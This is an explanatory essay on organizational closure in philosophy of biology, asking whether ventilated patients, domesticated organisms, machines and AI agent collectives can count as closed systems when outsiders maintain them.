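# Organizational closure in systems kept going by others: patients, domesticated organisms and AI collectives

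## What organizational closure is

Organizational closure is a concept in theoretical biology and the philosophy of biology. A system has it when its parts produce and maintain one another, as the parts of a living cell do. Writers on the subject often use it to distinguish organisms from artifacts, which outsiders build and repair. But many organisms also need outsiders. Some hospital patients need a ventilator to breathe, and domestic silk moths rely on people to house, feed and breed them. A group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own and hand work to each other) likewise runs only as long as a company powers and repairs its servers. How much this reliance on others counts against closure depends on exactly how closure is defined.

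### Processes and constraints

The idea behind closure goes back at least to Kant, who described organisms as self-organizing. In 1967 the psychologist Jean Piaget proposed that a living thing is open to matter and energy while its organization forms a closed circle. The difficulty was to say what the circle consists of. The water cycle is also circular, since rain feeds rivers, rivers feed seas and seas feed clouds, but it hardly seems organized in the way a cell is. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, address this difficulty by distinguishing processes from constraints.

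A process is a change that uses something up or turns it into something else, such as the breakdown of sugar. A constraint shapes a process without being changed by it. Bich, in *Biological Organization* (2024), gives the example of a pipe that carries pond water across hills to a tank. The water would practically never get there by diffusion alone. The pipe limits which way the water can move, and the flow leaves the pipe unchanged. An enzyme does the same for a chemical reaction. It holds the reacting molecules in position so that bonds break or form more easily, then releases them and returns to its starting shape. The cell membrane is also a constraint. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, point out that it keeps the substances inside the cell at workable concentrations.

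"Unchanged" needs a timescale. Halfway through a reaction the enzyme is clinging to other molecules, and over a long enough stretch it falls apart. Only over one full reaction does it come out as it went in. So Montévil and Mossio define a constraint relative to a process and a timescale. Given a process in which A becomes B, a thing C is a constraint on that process at timescale τ if and only if:

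1. at τ, the process under the influence of C differs from the process without it, as far as B is concerned;
2. at τ, the process leaves unchanged those aspects of C that make the difference.

They put both conditions in terms of symmetry. The process differs with and without C, which is an asymmetry, and the relevant aspects of C stay the same over time, which is a symmetry. On this definition, whether something is a constraint depends on the process being considered. ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, is not a constraint on a reaction that uses its energy, because the reaction consumes it. But it is a constraint on the wider transfer of energy from sugar breakdown to that reaction, because it is the same at the end of the transfer as at the start.

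### From dependence to closure

Constraints wear out, and something has to renew them. One constraint, C₁, depends on another, C₂, when C₂ constrains a process that produces aspects of C₁. These must be aspects that C₁ needs to act as a constraint and that would not appear without the process. The two constraints may act at different timescales. Enzymes, for example, depend on ribosomes, which build proteins, and on messenger RNA, which carries the instructions. Both shape how the enzyme is built without being used up.

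The dependence is direct if no later process contributes to the same aspect of C₁. For example, messenger RNA directly affects how many copies of a protein the cell makes, but it affects the protein's final shape only indirectly, because other molecules act on the protein afterwards.

A set of constraints is then closed, according to Montévil and Mossio, when:

1. each member depends directly on at least one other member;
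2. for each member, at least one other member depends on it, directly or indirectly;
3. the set does not divide into two closed sets.

Montévil and Mossio call the first two conditions "overall closure" and all three "strict closure", and they mean strict closure unless they say otherwise. The third condition stops two separate systems from counting as one. Their example is a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. If hunting and cooking both count as constraints, the members depend on one another, but the hunters' work affects the others only through further processes. Montévil and Mossio consider such a group to have overall closure but not strict closure.

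Under the first condition, each constraint Cᵢ in the set must depend directly on at least one other constraint Cⱼ in the set. A constraint that meets this condition can also depend on any number of things outside the set. Montévil and Mossio explicitly allow this. In their illustration of a network of five constraints, C₂, C₃ and C₄ both depend on others and support others, and these three form the closed system. C₁ depends on others but supports none, while C₅ supports others but depends on none and so belongs to the environment. Closure always holds relative to surroundings that contain outside constraints like C₅. The closed set also marks the boundary of the system, although philosophers dispute how objective that boundary is.

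In a simple loop of constraints, each constraint arises on the timescale at which the next one works. Around the whole loop, the differences between working time and production time therefore add up to zero. So unless all the timescales are equal, some constraints must work more slowly than they arise and others faster. For example, alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme involved in hardening bone, works more slowly than it arises, because the cell makes it faster than the bone mineralizes. Closure therefore can't be observed in a snapshot. For an adult mammal, Montévil and Mossio think the observer has to consider timescales from a fraction of a second up to a substantial part of the animal's life.

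The definition does rule out a member that only outsiders maintain. If workers patch Bich's pipe and no other part of the waterworks helps to renew it, the pipe is not in a closed set with the rest of the waterworks, however useful it is. Mutual influence is not enough for closure either. *The Triadic Principle of Biology* (2026) stresses that A and B may affect each other without producing or maintaining each other. A thermostat and a heater are related in this way.

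So a system can receive outside maintenance and still be closed. But to show that a particular system of this kind is closed, someone has to find the dependencies inside it.

### Rosen's stricter requirement

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had set a stricter condition in his book *Life Itself* (1991). He took from Aristotle the distinction between a material cause, which is what a thing comes from, and an efficient cause, which is what brings it about. If a mapping f takes A to B, then A is the material cause of B and f is the efficient cause. When a cell makes glucose 6-phosphate, the material causes are glucose and ATP, and the efficient cause is the enzyme hexokinase. For Rosen, a material system is an organism if and only if it is closed to efficient causation, meaning that it makes all its own efficient causes, which in metabolism are catalysts. Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues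 (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, regard that much as uncontroversial, but they report confusion about the logic Rosen used to reach it.

Cornish-Bowden and Cárdenas (2021), in *The essence of life revisited*, illustrate the requirement with a toy chemistry. Three food molecules, S, T and U, come in from outside, and three reactions follow:

- S + T → ST, with STU as the catalyst
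- ST + U → STU, with SU as the catalyst
- S + U → SU, with STU as the catalyst again

The products all decay, so the system has to keep making them. It makes both of its catalysts, and only food comes from outside.

This small system also meets the 2015 definition, since SU and STU depend on each other. Suppose the third reaction needs a second catalyst, X, which the system cannot make and a technician adds every morning. SU and STU still depend directly on each other, so the pair remains closed by the 2015 definition, with X in the position of C₅. But the system no longer meets Rosen's requirement, at least as Cornish-Bowden and Cárdenas state it, because it needs a catalyst that it does not make. If X instead catalyses the third reaction without STU, SU depends on nothing inside the system, and the system fails both tests. The 2015 definition therefore distinguishes an outside catalyst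 that works alongside an inside one from an outside catalyst that replaces it.

Montévil and Mossio believe that their account is consistent with Rosen's. They report him as requiring that the system produce every efficient cause *within the system*, and one could reply that this doesn't cover X, which is outside it. The two accounts are much harder to reconcile on the reading in Piedrafita, Montero and colleagues (2010), *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System*. There the organism must make every catalyst essential to its survival, since it "cannot rely on any external agent for maintaining it". A patient on a ventilator seems to fail that standard, but healthy people may fail it too.

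Vitamins are a test case for organizational closure. People have to get them from food, and Reactome's *Defects in vitamin and cofactor metabolism* notes that a deficiency causes disease. Many vitamins are more than fuel or building material because they bind to enzymes as coenzymes. VCU Libraries' *Vitamins and Minerals Involved in Energy Metabolism* defines a coenzyme as an organic molecule that an enzyme requires to catalyze a specific reaction. LibreTexts' *Vitamins as coenzymes* states that humans need vitamin B12 for two essential enzyme reactions, one of which turns homocysteine into the amino acid methionine. A healthy adult therefore relies on catalysts with a working part that the body cannot make.

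The closest published discussion appears to be about metal ions. Many enzymes need a metal such as zinc or magnesium, and no organism makes metals. Cornish-Bowden and Cárdenas acknowledge that this looks like an objection to Rosen. They answer that organisms do make the molecules that trap metal ions and bring them into the cell. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, for example, makes pseudopaline, which captures zinc and nickel. The same answer could apply to vitamins, since the body makes proteins that bind B12 and carry it to the tissues. A defender of Rosen could add that a vitamin is just another nutrient, a material cause of the finished enzyme, and that the body still assembles the enzyme.

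These replies probably protect Rosen's account from the vitamin objection, but they loosen "made inside" to something like "assembled inside, from parts that the organism can take in". That requires deciding how complete a part may be when it arrives. An amino acid is plainly food, a complete enzyme dripped into a vein plainly isn't, and a vitamin is somewhere between the two. Cornish-Bowden and Cárdenas run into similar trouble with the cedar aphid, which cannot make the amino acid tryptophan and relies on two species of symbiotic bacteria, neither of which has the whole pathway for making it. They treat the aphid as an extreme case of how hard it can be to say what an individual organism is. The 2015 definition is easier to apply to these cases. An enzyme that uses B12 depends directly on other constraints inside the body, and it makes no difference that the enzyme also needs something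 from the diet.

### Closed and open at once

Organizational closure applies to a system's constraints, while its processes remain open to matter and energy from outside. The constraints decay, and rebuilding them takes work, which requires outside energy. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) concludes that closure occurs only in thermodynamically open systems. A cell, for example, has to keep drawing energy from its environment to replenish its enzymes, and it dies if the replenishing stops. Bich also describes organisms as taking in matter and energy, while the parts that use them are produced by the activity those parts make possible.

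A system maintains itself with respect to a given environment, in which it can constrain some of the conditions it depends on. Mossio and colleagues wrote in a 2009 footnote that self-maintenance "has nothing to do with 'independence' from the environment". One of their examples is a liquid in a dish heated from below. Above a certain temperature, the liquid organizes itself into rotating Bénard cells, and each cell determines the direction in which billions of molecules turn. The pattern lasts only as long as somebody leaves the heat on, but Mossio and colleagues still count it as self-maintaining.

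This shows that needing outside conditions, even ones that a person controls, was never meant to disqualify a system. But a burner supplies heat and does not mend a broken cell, and the footnote is about environments and external conditions in general and does not mention technicians or nurses. Whether repair by outsiders is one more outside condition needs a separate argument.

### Functions, and the trouble with flames

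The 2009 paper is mainly about biological functions, and its account of them builds on closure. A part has a function, on this account, if and only if:

1. the part contributes to maintaining the organization of the system;
2. some of the constraints which that organization exerts produce and maintain the part;
3. the system is organizationally differentiated, meaning that it generates distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

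The heart meets all three conditions because it keeps the organism going by pumping blood, the organism produces and maintains it, and the organism has many other organs that do other things. Food and oxygen meet the first and third conditions but not the second, since the organism does not produce them. Mossio and colleagues call such things useful rather than functional, even when the organism would die without them. A footnote to the second condition also uses production and maintenance together to distinguish biological traits from artifacts. The second condition again uses the phrase "some constraints", so a part can have a function even if outsiders help maintain it.

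A candle flame fails the third condition. It helps keep itself alight by keeping the temperature high enough for burning, vaporizing the wax and setting up a current of air that pulls in oxygen. But the flame as a whole does all three, so they don't count as separate functions. Its chemical components combine to produce a single large-scale pattern, and it builds no separate structures that could divide up the work, whereas a cell makes both a membrane and enzymes.

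In 2009 Mossio and colleagues counted flames as closed, because closure then meant a circular causal relation between a large-scale pattern and the small-scale activity that generates it. Montévil and Mossio's 2015 definition is stricter. Each constraint must depend on at least one *other* constraint in the set, so a closed set needs at least two members, and a flame, with its single pattern, seems to offer only one. Mossio and colleagues also allowed in 2009 that the water cycle might be self-maintaining, though undifferentiated, whereas Montévil and Mossio exclude it from closure because clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another without constraining one another. Mossio is an author of both papers, so this looks like a tightening of one idea rather than a disagreement between schools. The Bénard cells are therefore weak evidence about closure in the later sense. They show that self-maintenance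 can go with outside supply, but they may well not be closed by the 2015 standard.

### Closure and agency

A closed system need not be an agent. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without an observer drawing the boundary (individuality). It must at least sometimes be the source of changes in how it and its environment interact (interactional asymmetry). And it must regulate that interaction by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by those norms (normativity). The paper traces such norms in living things to precariousness, the tendency of an organism's parts to decay unless its own activity renews them. A bacterium that swims toward food meets all three conditions. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the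 source of the movement, but the person's norms do not regulate the tremor, so it is not an action.

Closure bears on individuality, which is a precondition for the other two conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues count a cell or an animal as an individual because it produces and maintains itself. They give the example of a kitten being warmed by its mother. The kitten is not the agent in that exchange, because its mother is doing the warming, but it is still an individual because it goes on producing and repairing its own body. They mention a patient under a surgeon's knife as a similar case.

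## The argument that outside maintenance rules artifacts out

Writers who deny that artifacts are closed usually start by observing that artifacts, unlike the kitten, do not produce or repair themselves. The best-known example is a watch.

### Kant's watch and self-producing systems

In Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790), the parts of a watch exist for the sake of one another, because each wheel is there to move other parts. But no wheel produces another. A watchmaker produced them all, working from an idea of the whole. Kant adds that a watch does not replace lost parts, make up for parts missing from the start, or repair itself when it goes wrong. He expects living things to do all of this. A tree turns the material it absorbs into its own kind of matter. It produces leaves, which in turn keep it alive, so stripping them repeatedly kills the tree.

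Kant objects that the watch does not repair itself, not that somebody else repairs it. Human help does not seem to trouble him when he writes about plants either, because one of his examples is a bud grafted onto a different tree, where it grows into a plant of its own kind.

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela drew a similar contrast between autopoietic systems, which produce themselves, and allopoietic systems, which produce something else, as a loom produces cloth. Their full definition, reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Autopoietic Machine*, describes an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produce components. These components interact to regenerate the network that produced them, and they make the network a distinct unit in space. The definition requires the network to produce its own components but does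 not limit how much outside help it can receive.

A system can also produce both itself and something else. The cyberneticist Stafford Beer, in his preface to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, points out that an observer can treat an autopoietic system as allopoietic by drawing a larger boundary around it. A cow produces cow tissue, but to someone studying the whole dairy farm it is a component that produces milk. Beer thinks this does not make the smaller system any less autopoietic.

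### Four claims about artifacts

Later writers often run together four claims about artifacts:

1. Others made the artifact.
2. Others repair it.
3. It serves others' purposes.
4. Its own activity makes no difference to whether it persists.

All four are true of an ordinary clock, which may be why they are easy to confuse.

The first claim, about origin, has few defenders. Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, argues that organisms are not machines, but he would count a living system built from scratch by synthetic biologists as acting on its own behalf if it then maintained and regenerated itself. Symons (2010), in *The Individuality of Artifacts and Organisms*, agrees that a wholly engineered organism would be as much an individual as any other, because individuality rests on how the parts depend on one another, not on how they came to do so. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines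 Develop Autonomous Agency?*, give origin more weight, stressing that every organism comes from an earlier organism, whereas a flame can appear spontaneously. That may be a good reason to distinguish organisms from flames, but it doesn't bear on closure, which depends on what a system's parts do for one another now.

In a 2009 footnote, Mossio and colleagues suggest using both origin and maintenance to distinguish an organism's traits from artifacts. An organism produces its traits and continues to maintain them. A self-maintaining organization also produces artifacts, but they do not depend on that organization for their ongoing maintenance. A hammer, for instance, can outlast the smith who made it. This is almost the reverse of the complaint that artifacts need other people to repair them. It also has the awkward consequence that a server engineers have to keep mending is less clearly an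 artifact than the hammer, because the server does depend on people for its maintenance. Mossio and colleagues write only that the difference "could provide a relevant criterion", and they leave artifacts for later work.

Nicholson states the second claim most clearly. He writes that the means of producing a machine lie outside it, so it needs outsiders to maintain it as well as to build it. Someone has to work out when a defective part needs repair or replacement, and then do the job in time. In an organism, he says, all of this happens from within. Taken literally, that is false, since dentists fill people's teeth. But his main point is probably that a machine has no repair processes of its own, and its need for outside maintenance is a sign of this.

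Purpose matters more to Nicholson than repair. He thinks the most important difference is that a machine works toward the ends of its maker or user, while an organism works to keep itself going. Symons also relies on purpose. He thinks the function its designer chose is mostly what makes a ship the individual it is. A sunken ship is therefore still a ship, though a defective one, whereas an organism whose parts have stopped depending on one another is dead.

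But people use organisms too, and neither Nicholson nor Symons thinks this turns them into artifacts. Nicholson writes that breeders and genetic engineers "hijack" an organism's activity and so give it functions it would not otherwise have. Symons imagines a zebra whose owner keeps it for meat. He says the zebra is a meat machine only in the sense that a crab is an ashtray when somebody stubs out a cigarette on its shell. Kant had already distinguished the internal form of a horse or an ox from the uses people find for it. So a system can serve others and still have closure. To be a machine, it would have to serve *only* others and have no ends of its own, and Nicholson argues that machines have no ends of their own because they do not maintain themselves.

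This leads to the fourth claim. Nicholson notes that a thermostat or a homing torpedo exists whether it is on or off, whereas an organism must keep operating to exist. Mossio and colleagues make the same point about closed systems in general, whose activity is necessary but not sufficient for their existence. Maturana and Varela's autopoietic theory is less help here. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, agree with critics that it is too abstract and does not sufficiently develop ideas such as the intrinsic instability of living systems.

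### Language models and software agents

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the argument to ChatGPT and similar systems. They test large language models against the three conditions for agency proposed in 2009 and conclude that the models fail two, individuality and normativity, and partly fail the other, interactional asymmetry. These conclusions don't depend on how well a model performs. The paper is about agency, but its individuality condition involves self-production and therefore closure.

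Under individuality, Barandiaran and Almendros write that a language model's existence and maintenance are "reliant on external human intervention and tools". This broad form of the repair claim can't establish on its own that the model isn't an individual, as another of their examples shows. A nurse's care for a hospital patient serves the patient's norms. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that the care is not the patient's own action, but they do not conclude that the patient has stopped being an individual. Barandiaran and colleagues had said in 2009 that a patient in surgery is still an individual.

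Their other reasons are better. They say that a language model is not produced by its own activity, or even directly affected by it. Training sets the model's numerical parameters, and generating text afterwards doesn't change them. It leaves only the text itself, which becomes input for the next word. The underlying hardware works the same way whatever the processing is for, and is unaffected even by whether any takes place. Under normativity, they add that the model is not precarious and that its goals come from outside, through an error measure that its developers chose. So they use the second, third and fourth claims together, and the fourth is the one that separates the model from the patient.

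Barandiaran and Almendros also admit that it is hard to say what "the system" is in this case. It might be the input as it passes through the calculation, the trained network, or the machine that runs it. They think that the additions that turn a model into a software agent, such as memory, planning and tools, can make it more of a source of its own behavior but do not give it individuality or norms. They mention groups of interacting agents only as a way to get tasks done more reliably, and do not consider whether such a group could be an individual.

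Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, reaches a similar conclusion, but his argument doesn't depend on artifacts being repaired by others. He argues directly from closure, which he thinks organisms have and current AI systems lack. An algorithm can produce surprising results, but its instructions and computing environment stay fixed while it runs, because someone set them in advance.

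Jaeger's second argument is that a cell does not separate software from hardware as a computer does. Engineers keep the two as separate as they can so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell, enzymes read the DNA, the DNA specifies the enzymes, and the enzymes fold into working shape only in the chemical surroundings that the whole cell maintains, as if running a program built the processor that reads it. Jaeger accepts that software can imitate this circularity. Researchers have long produced self-copying patterns in cellular automata, which are grids whose units change by simple rules, and some formal systems have operations that rewrite the program's own rules. But he denies that such a simulation would have the full capacities of a living system.

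Jaeger also relies heavily on the idea of purpose. In his view, algorithms, like cars and lawn mowers, always act on behalf of some person or organization, even when programmers specify the goal very indirectly. He predicts that artificial general intelligence is extremely unlikely within the current approach to AI, but that is a separate matter, since a system could be extremely capable and still build none of its own parts.

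Soto and Sonnenschein write that a supposed AI agent could not maintain or reproduce itself or generate its own hardware, and that any agency it appeared to have would belong to its makers. However, a system that needs others to maintain it may still do some of its own maintenance, so needing others is not the same as being unable to maintain itself.

### The repair argument and the counterexample

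The version of the argument that depends on repair, with repair widened to outside maintenance of any kind, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Artifacts depend on outside maintenance.
2. No system that depends on outside maintenance is organizationally closed.
3. Therefore no artifact is organizationally closed.

The counterexample argument is directed at premise 2:

1. If outside maintenance were enough to exclude closure, patients on life support and domesticated organisms would not be closed.
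2. Patients on life support and domesticated organisms are closed.
3. Therefore outside maintenance is not enough to exclude closure.

The first step is hard to deny, because patients and domesticated organisms plainly receive outside maintenance. The second step, that they are still organizationally closed, is a claim about biology. A patient on a ventilator still has a heart that supplies the liver with blood and a liver that makes proteins the blood needs. A silk moth that depends on people for food still builds its own tissues. A single closed patient would be enough to refute premise 2.

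One reply is that these patients are not closed, which fits the strict reading of Rosen, on which an organism cannot rely on any external agent to maintain it. But then closure no longer separates organisms from artifacts, because patients are classed with watches, and healthy people who need vitamins may be too. A second reply limits premise 2 to repair in the narrow sense, which excludes feeding and breathing support, but surgeons also repair patients. A third reply is that patients maintained themselves before they fell ill and that silk moths descend from wild insects. This may be true and relevant to some other question, but it replaces the claim about repair with one about history.

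The most promising reply is to weaken premise 2 to the claim that a system is not closed if outsiders do *all* the work of maintaining its parts. This claim follows from Montévil and Mossio's 2015 definition, and patients are not a counterexample to it. But premise 1 then has to be stronger. Pointing out that a machine needs a mechanic is no longer enough, because one must show that no part of the machine helps to maintain any other part.

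The counterexample therefore refutes premise 2 without settling whether the conclusion is true. A patient on a ventilator is closed, but it does not follow that a car is. Jaeger's argument is unaffected because he never used premise 2, and Nicholson could drop the premise and keep most of his case.

### A car, a thermostat and a self-repairing machine

The first three claims, that others made the system, that others keep it going and that it serves others' purposes, could all be true of a closed system. Suppose biologists build a bacterium from scratch, technicians keep it alive, and a drug company uses it to make insulin. Its enzymes and membrane could still maintain one another. The fourth claim, that the system's activity renews none of its own parts, does rule out closure, because the members of a closed set renew one another by what they do.

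Nicholson tests for this by imagining the system switched off. He writes that organisms cannot be switched off without losing their structural integrity. That claim is too strong, because clinics keep human embryos frozen for years and thaw them alive. A frozen embryo does almost nothing, but it also hardly decays, so nothing needs renewing while it is frozen. A better test is whether the system, when active, renews parts that would otherwise wear out.

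A car mostly fails this test, although running the engine somewhat affects how long the car lasts. The engine drives a pump that spreads oil over the bearings, and it turns the alternator, which recharges the battery. But the oil only slows the wear on the bearings and does not make new ones. Recharging is closer to renewal, since it restores the battery's ability to start the engine, but the battery does nothing to rebuild the alternator. The fourth claim, taken literally, is therefore slightly false of cars, but a car is still not closed.

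Thermostats have often seemed similar to organisms because they respond to changes and correct them. Nicholson reports that early cyberneticists treated this kind of behavior as evidence of purpose. They argued that if a mechanical dog behaves like a living dog, both must have the same kind of purposiveness. He answers with an eighteenth-century mechanical duck that swallowed grain and later excreted. After the death of its inventor, Jacques de Vaucanson, an examination found that the grain never reached the other end and that the droppings had been loaded beforehand. A system's internal organization is what matters. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady. Maturana and Varela, quoted in Protevi's *Autopoiesis outline*, describe an autopoietic machine as keeping its own organization constant while its components turn over.

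Some thermostats do protect the system they belong to. In an empty house in winter, a frost thermostat turns on the boiler before the heating pipes freeze and burst. If it is switched off, the heating system may well be ruined by spring, so this system looks like an organism by the switch-off test. The fourth claim is false of it, but it still isn't closed, because it didn't make any of its pipes, valves or sensors and won't replace them when they wear out.

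The hardest case is a machine that repairs itself. Suppose a robot has a mechanical arm that replaces worn wheels. The wheels depend on the arm, but if only technicians can mend the arm, it depends on nothing else in the robot, so the two do not form a closed set. If the robot instead has two arms, each of which makes and fits replacement parts for the other, the arms depend directly on each other. By the 2015 definition, the pair then appears to be closed, even if people deliver the metal and electricity.

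It is less clear how much of the work the arms must do themselves. Cutting a gear from a block of steel seems enough. Bolting on a factory-made gear is more doubtful, just as it was doubtful whether a vitamin counts as food or as a finished part. Occasional servicing by technicians would not matter. But if technicians took over all the repairs that the arms make to each other, the robot would be in the same position as the car.

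## Kinds of outside help and where the system ends

The people in the robot example deliver supplies, service the arms and, in the last version, take over the arms' repairs to each other. Only the takeover affects closure. The term "outside maintenance" is therefore too broad, and it helps to divide it into supply, repair and substitution. Outside control, the power to decide whether and how a system runs, is separate, because someone can have it without doing any maintenance.

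### Four kinds of outside help

A tomato plant in a garden may receive all four.

Supply is outside help that provides matter, energy or suitable surroundings. The gardener waters the plant and, in a cold spring, puts a glass cover over it. The plant uses up the water, so the water is not a constraint and cannot belong to a closed set. The glass is a constraint, since it slows the loss of heat without changing, but the plant does nothing to maintain it. Like C₅ in Montévil and Mossio's network, the glass supports the system from outside. Neither the water nor the glass breaks any dependence among the plant's own parts.

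In substitution, a device or person does the job of one of the system's own parts. A stake, for example, holds up a tomato plant whose stem is too weak to carry the fruit. Whether the system keeps its closure depends on what else the weakened part does and whether the remaining parts still maintain one another. The tomato's stem also carries water and sugar, so the staked plant keeps its closure.

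Repair restores or replaces the system's parts. If the wind splits the stem, the gardener can bind it with tape until the tissue grows back together. Organisms also repair themselves, and Montévil and Mossio regard dependence between constraints as the principle behind all such repair. They add that the difference between repair and replacement often depends on scale, since a body that replaces individual enzymes is also repairing its population of enzymes. They say that one constraint depends on another when its repair or replacement depends "(also)" on what the other does. The "also" allows a part of the system and an outside helper to share the work. Outside repair adds a dependence, and it removes one only if the inside part stops contributing.

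The gardener can also dig the plant up. This power is a form of outside control, and it changes none of the dependences while the gardener leaves the plant alone. The 2015 definition doesn't mention outside control, which matters more to accounts that require something beyond closure. Bich, for instance, describes living systems as building and repairing their parts by regulating their own activities in response to internal and external conditions. A tomato plant does some of this when it closes its leaf pores in dry weather. An outsider who made every such adjustment would be substituting for a regulating part as well as controlling the plant.

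### A worked example

The following example is an invented illustration built on the published definition. Imagine a droplet containing three enzymes, P, Q and R. P carries out the last step in making Q, Q does the same for R, and R does the same for P. All three decay within days. If an arrow means "helps to maintain", the dependences form a ring:

P → Q → R → P

Each enzyme depends directly on another and supports another, so the ring is closed. If we add an outside helper, H, we can test for closure by crossing out H and its arrows, leaving every other arrow as it was while H was at work, and checking whether each remaining constraint still has an arrow coming in and one going out.

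| What H does | Arrows while H is at work | Arrows after deleting H | Closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds the process that makes Q | P → Q → R → P, with raw material from H | P → Q → R → P | Yes |
| Replaces R | H → P → Q | P → Q | No |
| Rebuilds P, Q and R, which also go on rebuilding one another | P → Q → R → P, and H → P, Q, R | P → Q → R → P | Yes |
| Rebuilds P, Q and R, which no longer rebuild one another | H → P, Q, R | None | No |

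When H replaces R, nothing inside the droplet maintains P, and Q no longer maintains anything. The droplet lost closure when R stopped working, although it might run for years with H in place. Deleting H only makes the loss easier to see.

H does the same thing in both repair cases, but the enzymes do different things. A made-up example shows how to tell the cases apart. Suppose the droplet has 100 copies of each enzyme and needs at least 50 of each, and 40 percent of the copies decay each day. The droplet makes 30 new copies of each per day and a technician adds 10. If R stopped working, the number of copies of P would fall toward 25, where daily decay equals the 10 copies the technician adds. This is below the 50 the droplet needs, so P depends on R.

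But suppose the technician adds 40 copies a day, so that there would be 100 copies of P even if R did nothing. On a strict reading of the 2015 definition, P does not depend on R, even though R is still making P, because there would be enough P anyway. One could reply that P depends on whichever processes actually produce it, and the definition doesn't clearly settle which reading is right. An outsider who duplicates all the inside work is therefore a harder case than one who shares it.

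Crossing H out of the diagram shows whether the parts maintain one another now, while sending the technician home shows how long the system would last alone. In the feeding case, the diagram still has a ring after H is crossed out, but the real droplet would soon run out of raw material and fall apart. Survival time is poor evidence about closure, because a hammer left in a drawer lasts for decades although none of its parts maintains any other. A better way to find the inside arrows is to leave the helper in place and block the inside parts one at a time.

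### More than one loop

A single ring is unusually easy to break. Montévil and Mossio point out that a closed system has this shape only if each constraint depends on just one other. Organisms are not like that, because many of their constraints depend on the same few things, such as the cell membrane, the ribosomes or the blood vessels. So add a fourth enzyme, S, to the droplet. Q helps to maintain S, and S helps to maintain P:

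P → Q → R → P  
P → Q → S → P

If H now replaces R, deleting H leaves P → Q → S → P, which is closed even if S cannot do R's job. Suppose R builds the chain of amino acids that becomes P, and S folds the chain into shape. While H builds the chain, P still depends on S for its shape, so the droplet is closed. Without H there would be no chain to fold, and the droplet would fail within days.

Loops can also meet the first two conditions for closure too easily. Take the original ring and add two more enzymes, X and Y, that maintain each other. Let R help to maintain X as well:

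P → Q → R → P  
R → X  
X → Y → X

Each of the five enzymes has an arrow coming in and an arrow going out. That is enough for closure as defined in *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology* (El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite, 2025), which gives only the first two conditions. But X and Y could disappear without affecting P, Q and R, so the five hardly make up one system. By the same standard, a pet snake that gives nothing back would form a closed set with its keeper. Montévil and Mossio's third condition prevents the five enzymes from counting as one closed set, because they divide into two.

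Read literally, however, the third condition excludes too much. Suppose Y also helps to maintain Q. P, Q and R now need X and Y as much as X and Y need them, but the wording still excludes the five because they can be divided into two groups, each with its own ring. A condition from graph theory, strong connectivity, seems to fit the purpose better. It requires that one can get from any member to any other by following the arrows. This excludes the snake and its keeper but admits loops that support each other.

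### Counting the helper in

So far H has been outside the droplet by assumption. In the replacement case, counting it as part of the droplet doesn't by itself produce closure, because the arrows are still H → P → Q, with nothing to maintain H and nothing for Q to support. But suppose H is a metal catalyst, and Q coats it and keeps renewing the surface it needs to work. Then H → P → Q → H is a ring. The set is closed only if it includes H, so whether the system is closed seems to depend on where one draws its boundary.

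El-Hani and colleagues count an item as inside a system if it both depends on and supports constraints in the system, wherever it is physically located. A bacterium in the gut that helps the body but gets nothing from it is outside. Fire can be inside an ecosystem. In some savannas the plants have traits that make them burn more readily and so influence how often fires occur, and the fires in turn bring on regrowth. Where the vegetation has no such influence, fire is an outside constraint, however important its effects. By this rule, H became part of the system when Q began to renew its surface, even though a technician put it there.

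El-Hani and colleagues also suggest measuring how open a system is by comparing the number of constraints inside it with the number that only support it or only depend on it. For the ring with outside repair, the ratio is three to one. The measure is crude because it counts a helper who occasionally adds a drop of enzyme the same as a helper the droplet cannot do without.

Counting a helper as part of the system could mean that the smaller system no longer counts as closed. Montévil and Mossio attribute closure only to the largest set of constraints that depend on one another. The heart and lungs depend on each other, for example, but only the organism as a whole is closed. By the same rule, if two organisms depend directly on each other, the pair is closed and neither organism is closed alone. Since organisms often rely on others, most would then lose their closure.

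Montévil and Mossio try to avoid this by measuring how tightly dependences cluster in space. They start with a small volume V inside one of two cells that depend on each other, and define K(V) as the number of dependences inside V, counting only those that belong to the closed system as a whole. K(V) rises quickly as V grows to include the rest of the cell, levels off beyond the cell's edge, and rises again when V reaches the second cell. The boundaries are where the increase collapses. The measure also includes the spatial scale of each dependence, so functions the two cells share show up separately at a larger scale. Each cell then has a "tendency to closure", which is a matter of degree. Montévil and Mossio expect it to be weaker in a biofilm than in a single bacterium.

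They treat an animal's cells differently. A single skin cell makes a negligible difference to the body, and usually only tissues and organs act as constraints at the level of the whole body. The cell's closure can therefore exist within the body's closure without merging into it.

The clustering measure works well for the droplet and its technician because the technician's body contains an enormous number of dependences and the droplet a handful, with perhaps one or two between them. But the investigator needs some prior idea of where the cells are to choose a starting point, and the procedure is better at confirming a boundary than at discovering one.

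### Whether the boundary is objective

All these methods start from a list of constraints. Critics of the theory argue that the list is not an objective feature of the system, because investigators can change the number of constraints and the relations between them by redescribing the system. Montévil and Mossio allow investigators to group constraints that act along a chain of processes, as when several proteins help another protein to fold. For example, if someone groups the droplet's P, Q and R together as "the enzymes", the droplet has one constraint with no *other* constraint to depend on, so it is not closed on that description.

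Describing a system differently can also create closure. The critics argue that a candle flame, the standard example of a system too simple to have functions, is closed on a more thorough analysis. One such analysis separates the hot zone of the flame from the current of rising air. The heat drives the current, and the current brings the oxygen that keeps the zone hot. The division is not arbitrary, because the hot zone can exist without the current. On a spacecraft, where hot air does not rise, a candle still burns with a faint, round flame.

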